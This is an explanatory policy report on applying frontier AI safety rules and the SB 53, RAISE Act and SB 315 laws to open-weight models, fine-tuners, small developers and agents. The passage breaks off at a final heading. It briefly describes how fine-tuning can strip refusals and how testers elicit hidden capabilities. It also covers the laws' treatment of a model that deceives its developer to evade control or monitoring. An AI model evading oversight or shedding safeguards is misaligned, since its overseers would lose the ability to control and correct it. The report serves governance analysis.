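# Applying frontier AI evaluation and certification rules to open-weight models, smaller developers and AI agents

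## What frontier AI safety rules assume about the developer

Frontier AI safety rules set out what developers of the most capable AI models of the day, called "frontier" models, must do before and after people start using them. Some are laws, some are voluntary codes, and many are companies' own policies. They deal mostly with severe harms, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Nearly all of them require developers to test for dangerous abilities and add protections if the tests find any.

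Frontier AI safety rules began as company policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, and the policies then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers who adopted the companies' procedures also adopted assumptions about what kind of developer would carry them out.

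The developer these rules assume trains a model and keeps its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, on its own servers. Customers reach the model through an app or a paid connection. A closed model is one they can reach only through a service that the developer or a licensed host controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A downstream modifier is a person or firm that changes a model someone else trained. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on websites. A small developer may match the assumed developer in every respect except size.

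### What the company policies have in common

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve company policies on nine elements in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. Nine specify when or how often to test. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give them for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during the tests.

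These counts suggest a problem with applying the policies to open-weight models. Every policy includes deployment safeguards, but METR notes that these work only while the developer holds the weights. Eliciting a model's full capabilities matters most when strangers can alter the model, yet fewer policies include this than any other element.

The counts show whether a policy mentions an element but give little indication of how firmly the company has committed to it. The policies also change often. The comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, reports that five of the largest developers have published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and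 clear decision authority.

### From trigger to audit

A rule needs a trigger, a fact that brings a developer under it. Lawmakers often choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can count it before any testing. The US state laws use it to define a "frontier developer" and add a revenue test for their heaviest duties. The EU AI Act uses it to help identify "systemic-risk models", its most heavily regulated class. Company policies rely more on capability. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% on a public programming benchmark. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months' worth of improvements to a model following its initial training. All these triggers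 depend on there being one identifiable developer who trained the model and knows the figures. A firm that modifies a downloaded model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

The next step is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For dangerous capabilities, testers compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI's policy, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A model that refuses to answer can look weaker than it is, so careful testers try to get past the refusals. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. They may also improve the scaffold (or harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. According to METR, both can raise a model's capabilities substantially. For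 this reason, OpenAI's policy treats any single round of such testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

This step assumes that the tested product resembles the deployed one. That assumption holds reasonably well for a chatbot on its developer's servers, but poorly for weights that a stranger can retrain over a weekend or a model that a customer connects to new tools. Under OpenAI's policy, which partly accounts for this, testers should match their methods to the access users will have, including by fine-tuning the model if the company plans to release its weights. A tampering test is an evaluation that alters the model itself to estimate what a determined user could get from it.

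If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Refusal training changes the weights, so it stays in a downloaded copy unless someone trains it away. Input and output filters, account checks and usage monitoring are separate from the weights, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Controlled access also depends on users reaching the model through the developer. Microsoft's policy describes phased release to trusted users before general availability. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer opens access in steps and monitors the results of each one. Releasing downloadable weights can be the last step, but the developer cannot reverse it.

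The mismatch is clearest in weight security. Eleven companies commit to stopping outsiders from obtaining their model weights, some of them against state-backed attackers, but an open-weight release gives the weights to everyone. Google DeepMind's policy allows such a release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is reasonable for a company that publishes some models and keeps others closed, but it replaces a security level that outsiders could check with a judgement that they would find hard to check.

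After deployment, the policies rely on the developer to monitor the model's use and intervene. Under xAI's policy, the company may revoke user accounts or temporarily shut a system down. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for withdrawing a model and replacing it with a weaker one. These measures assume that the developer can see how the model is used and can patch or withdraw it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open-weight models cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, and that a security fix reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the spread of risk after a weight release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

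Incident reporting depends on the same visibility. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have promised to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A developer can report only the incidents it finds in its own logs or hears about from the press or injured parties. When a model runs on thousands of private machines, there are no central logs, so the developer may have no incidents on record simply because nobody told it about them.

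Outside audit is the last step, where it happens at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their frameworks. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access to the models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days of access when they need weeks. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens the whole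 system, with permission to fine-tune it.

An open-weight release makes rules on outside testing easier to apply, because anyone with enough hardware can inspect and fine-tune the weights without asking permission. But outside testers may still lack the training data and the developer's internal test results. Unless the developer shared the weights early, they also find problems only after the public has the model.

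The policies also assume, usually implicitly, that the developer has the staff and money for every step. Expert testers, repeated evaluations, a security programme and a yearly outside review are ordinary expenses for a company with billions in revenue, but for a firm of twenty people they may exceed the cost of building the product.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

People use these three words loosely, but a rule that requires one does not ensure the others. For example, xAI built a set of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, and its policy commits it to deploying only systems that answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

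Asking the questions and counting the answers is an evaluation. An audit would check whether xAI ran the test when it said it would and kept to its own limit. An auditor could approve both without judging whether 1 in 20 is a safe limit. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, and said the review would not judge the substance of the outcomes. In certification, a recognised body would formally state that the system or the company meets a standard, and a customer could rely on that statement without reading the test results.

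The answer rate, the audit and the certificate each apply to something specific. The answer rate describes one system with its filters switched on. If the weights were public, a modified copy would have its own answer rate, and a buyer could not learn that rate from the audit or the certificate.

### Where the assumptions fail

| The rule takes for granted | Open-weight model | Downstream modifier | Small developer | Agent |
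|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identifiable developer | Holds at release, then weakens as others modify copies | Fails: at least two parties shaped the model | Holds | Often fails: model, scaffold and tools may come from different firms |
| Control over who uses the model | Fails | Holds only if the modifier hosts it | Holds if it hosts the model | Partly holds: the host controls accounts, but not everything the agent deals with |
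| Sight of that use | Fails | Holds only if the modifier hosts it | Holds if it hosts the model | Partly holds: logs may miss effects outside the system |
| Power to patch or withdraw | Fails for copies already downloaded | Reaches only the modifier's own version | Holds if it hosts the model | Partly holds: the host can stop the agent, but may not be able to undo its actions |
| Tested product resembles the deployed one | Fails once someone fine-tunes it | Fails if only the original model went through testing | Holds | Fails when the scaffold or tools change |
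| Staff and money to comply | Varies by developer | Often fails | Often fails | Varies by developer |

More than one column can apply to the same developer. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells it as an agent, a fairly common business plan, has the problems in all four.

A modifier can make a model less safe without intending to. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a firm that only wanted a better customer-service assistant may end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded. The original developer keeps some control when it hosts the fine-tuning. NVIDIA's policy, for instance, provides for limits on unrestricted fine-tuning of frontier models in its own customisation tool, but such limits do not apply to a modifier working from downloaded weights.

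How much these failures matter depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's policy compares the help a model provides with that of tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy compared it with "other available tools", a baseline that moves with each new model release. Under a moving baseline, one dangerous open-weight release makes the next look harmless because the capability is already available, and successive releases can each add a little risk while the total grows. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can impose strict duties on a developer whose model gives attackers nothing they couldn't already download. If a rule relies on marginal risk without naming a baseline, the developer is left to choose one.

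### Three questions and four responses

How well a rule fits a setting it was not written for depends on whom it covers, whether its test measures the danger in that setting, and whether the party it binds can comply. A rule may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a law may cover someone who modifies a model but require a sensible test that they cannot afford. It may also cover a large company that can easily comply, but require a test that describes only the unmodified model.

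When a rule fits a case poorly, rule-makers have four options. They can apply the rule unchanged, which keeps it simple and treats everyone alike, but developers cannot meet a duty to withdraw a dangerous model once copies are on other people's computers. They can exempt the case, as any compute threshold does for developers below it. An exemption spares small firms much paperwork, but it is safe only while the exempted models are less dangerous. They can keep the rule's purpose but change the method, as OpenAI's policy does when it calls for fine-tuning in the tests before a weight release. Or they can set duties by tier, so that the burden grows with the risk.

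METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in template that shows what tiers could look like for a developer behind the leaders. METR describes it as illustrative, not as a recommendation. The developer stays in the light tier while three conditions hold: its models score below a set level on general benchmarks, they score well below experts and leading models on cheap tests of hazardous knowledge and skills, and nobody has specially trained them on chemical or biological data. Even in this tier, the developer consults an outside auditor every three to six months. If any condition fails, the developer moves to the heavy tier, which requires intensive evaluations, yearly outside audits and a halt to development if security falls behind capability.

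The template saves small developers money where they most need it by using ordinary benchmarks, which cost far less than expert trials. In the heavy tier, it also lets a developer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing it with a model that someone else has already tested. Its weakness is that its example of the frontier is the state of the art in early 2024. A small firm that starts from a recent open-weight model would probably exceed those scores before doing any training, and would then have to meet the heavy tier's requirements on a budget suited to the light tier. Raising the threshold each year would avoid this problem, but the threshold would then depend on what competitors' models can do, and their progress does not make the firm's own model less dangerous.

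## One definition of a frontier developer in three US states

Training compute became the trigger in American state law even though California's governor had already vetoed a bill partly for relying on it. On 29 September 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would have imposed strict standards on a large model doing a trivial job but none on an equally dangerous small, specialised model. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

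Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the next bill, SB 53, was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and was much narrower than SB 1047, with a focus on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after his veto.

SB 53 only partly met his objection. Its duties are lighter, but it still identifies the models it covers by size, regardless of how they are used. The legislature accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. A reasonable argument for ignoring use is that the harms SB 53 addresses, such as expert help with a biological weapon, depend more on what a model can do than on which industry buys it. But compute is a poor guide to the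 ability of an unusually capable small model, and SB 53 has no second test to cover one.

### What New York and Illinois copied

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, contains the definitions that the other two states adopted. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is, roughly, a person who has trained a frontier model or started training one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

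"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

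Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report.

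New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the bill combined the compute threshold with a test of how much the developer had spent, and it banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models made by "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model to mimic a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's or to veto it, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by the legislation tracker MultiState. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of California's wording. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March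 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The compromise dropped distilled models, one kind of small but capable model that Newsom may have had in mind when he made his objection.

The third state was Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares the California statute with the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed.

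| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
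| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute | Same | Trains, or begins to train, a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Same as New York |
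| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt if the university is accredited and in the state | No exemption |

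*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the states' threshold definitions as materially identical and concludes that a developer covered in one state will almost certainly be covered in the others. That is true of a company like OpenAI but less certain for a firm that modifies someone else's model, because Illinois words its definition of a frontier developer differently.

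The change from "approaches" to "in detail" could affect what a company has to publish. A developer could describe its approach to risk thresholds by saying it sets them with expert advice and reviews them every year. A detailed description of how it handles them would probably have to include the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. New York can penalise a large developer that publishes a non-compliant document, and its regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules. A company active in all three states will probably write one framework that satisfies New York.

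Even in New York, developers choose their own tests. Each law requires a framework describing how the developer defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, but none prescribes an evaluation. An open-weight developer could test only the original model, with its refusals intact, and never run a tampering test. It would still comply if it described that procedure in its framework and followed it.

### Why they copied

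Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. They usually explain it in four ways. A legislature may learn from how a law has worked elsewhere, or it may imitate a state it respects without waiting for results. It may compete by adjusting its rules to attract or keep companies. Or it may give in to outside pressure, which here would come from companies that prefer to follow the same rule in all three states.

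Learning best explains California's path, since Newsom vetoed one bill, asked experts for advice and signed another, SB 53, based on that advice. New York and Illinois had little evidence of how SB 53 worked in practice, because Hochul agreed to its wording before it took effect and Illinois lawmakers voted less than five months after it did. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

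There is clear evidence that Illinois imitated California. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that smaller companies' models may one day need legislation. Another, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have created a consortium and a state review of the definitions, as SB 53 does, but SB 315 dropped both. Advocates may have helped carry the text between states. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists Secure AI Project among the sponsors of SB 53, and a group called Secure AI, apparently the same one, testified for the Illinois bill.

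There is little evidence that the states are competing for AI companies. Newsom did mention in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. But a state competing for these companies would normally offer lighter rules than its rivals, and New York and Illinois both added duties beyond California's. A developer would also gain little by moving its head office, because it would still want customers in all three states.

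Pressure from the companies is the best-supported explanation for the shared definition. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes in New York followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in the state capital and joined private negotiations, according to Moore (2026) in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. An OpenAI vice-president told Moore that the state laws were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of a federal one. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, writes that lawmakers were seeking such a standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

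Pressure for uniformity explains the shared definitions but not the differences between the laws. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois added an audit, which the start-up lobby opposed partly because it broke the common pattern. The companies that lobbied for uniformity host most of their models themselves, so they had less reason than a firm that modifies open models to care how the definition treats fine-tuning. The definition leaves this uncertain, and New York and Illinois copied it without resolving the question.

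### Open-weight models under the three laws

None of the three laws exempts open-weight models or sets separate duties for them. To "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights clearly fits that definition, so a frontier developer that publishes them must also publish a transparency report, just as it would for a chatbot. An open-weight developer can easily comply, because the report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

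Some provisions also suit open-weight models better than the company policies do. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so a developer does not have to secure weights it has already released, which would be impossible. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Marginal risk is therefore measured against a baseline that does not change when other companies release models.

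The incident reporting rules fit open-weight models less well. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and New York's and Illinois's from the time it has enough facts to believe that one has occurred. If the incident involves a copy on someone else's computer, the developer may never learn of it, and the deadline may never begin to run. Members of the public can also file reports, which helps a little. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but the laws leave unclear how long a downloaded copy counts as one of them, and others may have retrained it by the time an incident occurs.

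### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The status of companies that fine-tune those models is less clear. Under all three laws, a model's total compute includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

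Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and spends 10^22 more on fine-tuning it for legal work. The total for the new version is

3 × 10^26 + 10^22 = 3.0001 × 10^26.

The new version is therefore a frontier model, because its total compute is three times the threshold. The start-up contributed about one part in 30,000 of that total, or a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

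On the broad reading, the start-up is a frontier developer. It trained a version of a frontier model, and the law requires it to measure that version by adding the original run to its own. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to those "technical specifications", which include the counting rule. So the start-up would be responsible for the total, even though another company paid for nearly all of it.

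On the narrow reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer. The California and New York definitions cover a person who trained a frontier model and for that model "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The start-up used only 10^22 operations, and someone else used the rest. The counting rule still has a purpose on this reading, because it stops a developer from dividing its own training into stages that each stay under the limit. California's findings also support the narrow reading, since they include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The broad reading would make even a hobbyist with a rented graphics card a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with that aim.

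The narrow reading seems better in California and New York, though a cautious lawyer would not treat the question as settled. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are in scope. The broad reading is more plausible in Illinois, where the definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold but omits the words about what that person has used. It can still be read as meaning the person's own computing power.

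The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, included two sentences on this situation. The original developer would not have counted as the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person created. The person who made the new version would have counted if they met "the requirements of this definition" for that version. The text that passed the Senate omits both sentences. With the first, open-weight developers would have known that they had no duties for strangers' versions. The second would have helped our start-up less, because it refers back to the definition whose meaning is in doubt.

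Even if the broad reading is correct, the start-up's duties are modest as long as its revenue stays below $500 million. It must publish the basic transparency report before or when it releases its version. A model card, the information sheet that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as this report. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it must follow the whistleblower rules too. It does not need a framework, risk-assessment summaries or an audit. The civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law but would not face these penalties.

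The broad reading would be much more expensive for a big company outside the AI industry, because the revenue test counts revenue from all of a company's businesses. A bank with $2 billion in annual revenue that fine-tuned the same open model with the same 10^22 operations would become a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework, send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use and, in Illinois, pay for a yearly audit, even though the model's dangerous abilities came almost entirely from someone else's training. A minimum share of the compute, such as the one third used in EU guidelines, would prevent this.

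The counting rule can also create a gap. If a firm adds 2 × 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and the new version meets the law's definition of a frontier model. But the original developer never trained a frontier model, and on the narrow reading the firm did not use enough compute itself, so nobody would have to report on the new version.

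### The argument over small firms in Illinois

Jeremy Kudon runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies. Schweikert reports that during the Illinois debate Kudon warned that smaller companies which adapt frontier models, or work from open-source models trained with as much compute, "typically fall into that definition". He also argued that $500 million would seem small as the industry grew, and that the audit would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers.

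Supporters replied that the bill targeted the largest companies. OpenAI testified that focusing on the most capable models and the worst harms lets smaller companies thrive. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, who called risk assessment and incident reporting by the largest frontier developers a baseline of accountability and denied that they burden innovation. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

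Kudon was right that the definition might catch small firms, but wrong to suggest that they would have to pay for the audit, which applies only above the revenue threshold. His point about growth is stronger, because the law has no mechanism for raising the $500 million figure automatically. The supporters had a good answer on cost, but it did not address the definition. Telling a small firm that the law is aimed at bigger companies does not help it work out whether it must publish a transparency report. A sentence excluding minor modifications would have met his concern without reducing safety much, provided it did not also excuse people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards, which can take very little compute.

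### Agents and internal use

The three laws do not define agents, but two of their three kinds of catastrophic incident cover things an agent might do. One is carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful oversight, and the other is evading control. A large developer must cover these risks in its framework. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

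These duties fall on whoever trained the model. A firm that builds an agent by adding a scaffold and tools to another company's model has none. The model's developer is not responsible for harm that the model caused "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. Most losses caused by an agent would also be too small to report. If an agent stole $10 million from a company's accounts and nobody was hurt, the loss would be far below the $1 billion threshold, and no report would be due unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way described above.

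The laws regulate a company's internal use of its own models more fully. This matters because a developer may run an agent internally for months before any customer sees it. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that the model will circumvent oversight during internal use. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents from internal use, but it has no duty to assess the risk beforehand and does not have to issue a transparency report until it gives a third party access to the model.

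### Overseas developers of open-weight models

A developer can come under these laws without having an office in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's analysis, concludes that they apply to any developer whose frontier models are accessible to users in the three states. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If someone in Buffalo downloads and runs a Chinese model above the threshold, the model is arguably operating in New York, even if its developer has never done business there. California's law has no such clause, and Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside California.

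Which overseas developers this covers depends on training compute and revenue, which outsiders often can't check. Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10^26 operations today, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. An open-weight team inside a large technology group, such as the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, meets the revenue threshold because its affiliates' revenue counts. It would have the full duties once one of its models crossed the compute threshold. An independent laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the light duties, with no civil penalty for ignoring them, however capable its model was.

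New York and Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements from 2027, and both states will publish lists of the developers that file. The lists will show which foreign companies accept that the laws apply to them. A company that does not file may be below the thresholds or may have decided not to comply, and a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the country. The state also could not make the American firms that host the company's model for paying customers publish the missing transparency report, because hosting a model does not make a firm a frontier developer.

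## Who may audit AI in Illinois and California

Illinois requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit starting on 1 January 2028. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. California and New York do not require such an audit.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to examine them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on the Act's obligations in general. *The Artificial Intelligence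 Safety Measures Act* (2026), by another law firm, DLA Piper, reads it more narrowly, which fits the wording better. The omission of incident reporting is odd, because the Act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law also requires audits of incident reporting.

The auditor would probably start by checking that the framework addresses all ten topics on the Act's list. The auditor would then check whether the company did what its framework describes. For example, if the company promised biological-weapons tests before every release and a review by a senior safety officer, the auditor would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date and look for evidence that the officer saw the results in time. The auditor can also compare the published transparency report with the unredacted version.

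The last step is a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, the arrangements a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. The Act does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper points out, but the assessment must cover whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. In the example, the auditor would check whether the safety officer could delay a release.

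These steps don't require the auditor to test the model or judge the company's thresholds, so a developer can pass by faithfully following a weak framework. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. Anthropic backs that bill and OpenAI backs a narrower version.

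An Illinois auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could therefore qualify. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Illinois does not license or register auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

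The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The signed report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- the assessment of internal controls
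- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved and their conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper finds that the Act gives the state no explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. A developer that skips the audit faces civil penalties under the Act.

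### California's two kinds of auditor

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois mostly lets developers choose who audits them.

Under the first law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must tell the agency which California laws they audit against and which standards they apply. They may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for the same subject at the client in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards.

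The auditor's report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. It must also cover remedies for any deficiencies and whether the client followed its own safety protocols within the audit's scope. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so the public may learn less from an audit in California than from one in Illinois.

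The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher tier of auditor. An auditor can apply for recognition as an Independent Verification Organization (IVO), a body with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. The agency will write the criteria, which must take account of technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the client. IVOs may charge market rates and must report every year to the agency and legislature on their methods and funding.

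Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Neither definition includes a compute or revenue threshold. Under earlier drafts of California's SB 813, auditors would have assessed the AI system or model itself. In one version, analysed by the California State Assembly, the audit would have verified that the system or model complied with the law, or assessed it against an "advanced safety standard". In another, the audit would have checked whether the model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final wording covers a company's procedures instead, which brings California close to Illinois. An IVO may still assess a model's risks directly if a client asks, since SB 813 does not limit IVOs to compliance work.

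The "state law" in the definition is probably California's, because auditors must list the California laws they work under. An auditor who checked only compliance with the Illinois Act might therefore not need to register, even when working in San Francisco. But a developer active in both states will probably have one framework. An auditor who reviews it will also be checking its California controls, so a cautious auditor would register.

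### Child-safety audits for chatbots

The definition covers far more than frontier laboratories. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. According to a WilmerHale summary on the legal news site Mondaq, it requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, which hold social or emotional conversations with users. These audits would normally be covered AI audits, so the same register would include people who check a laboratory's controls on biological weapons and people who check a chatbot's protections for children.

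The Illinois audit applies to the developer that trained the model and covers rare, very large disasters, while the chatbot audit applies to the company that runs the service, whoever trained the model. A start-up that builds a companion from downloaded weights would therefore be the operator and could not avoid the audit. The operator also controls the filters, the account settings and the version of the model that children use, so it can fix most of what the auditor finds. The chatbot law gives children who suffer actual harm, and their parents, a right to sue, which puts pressure on operators that developers do not face under the Illinois Act.

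### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

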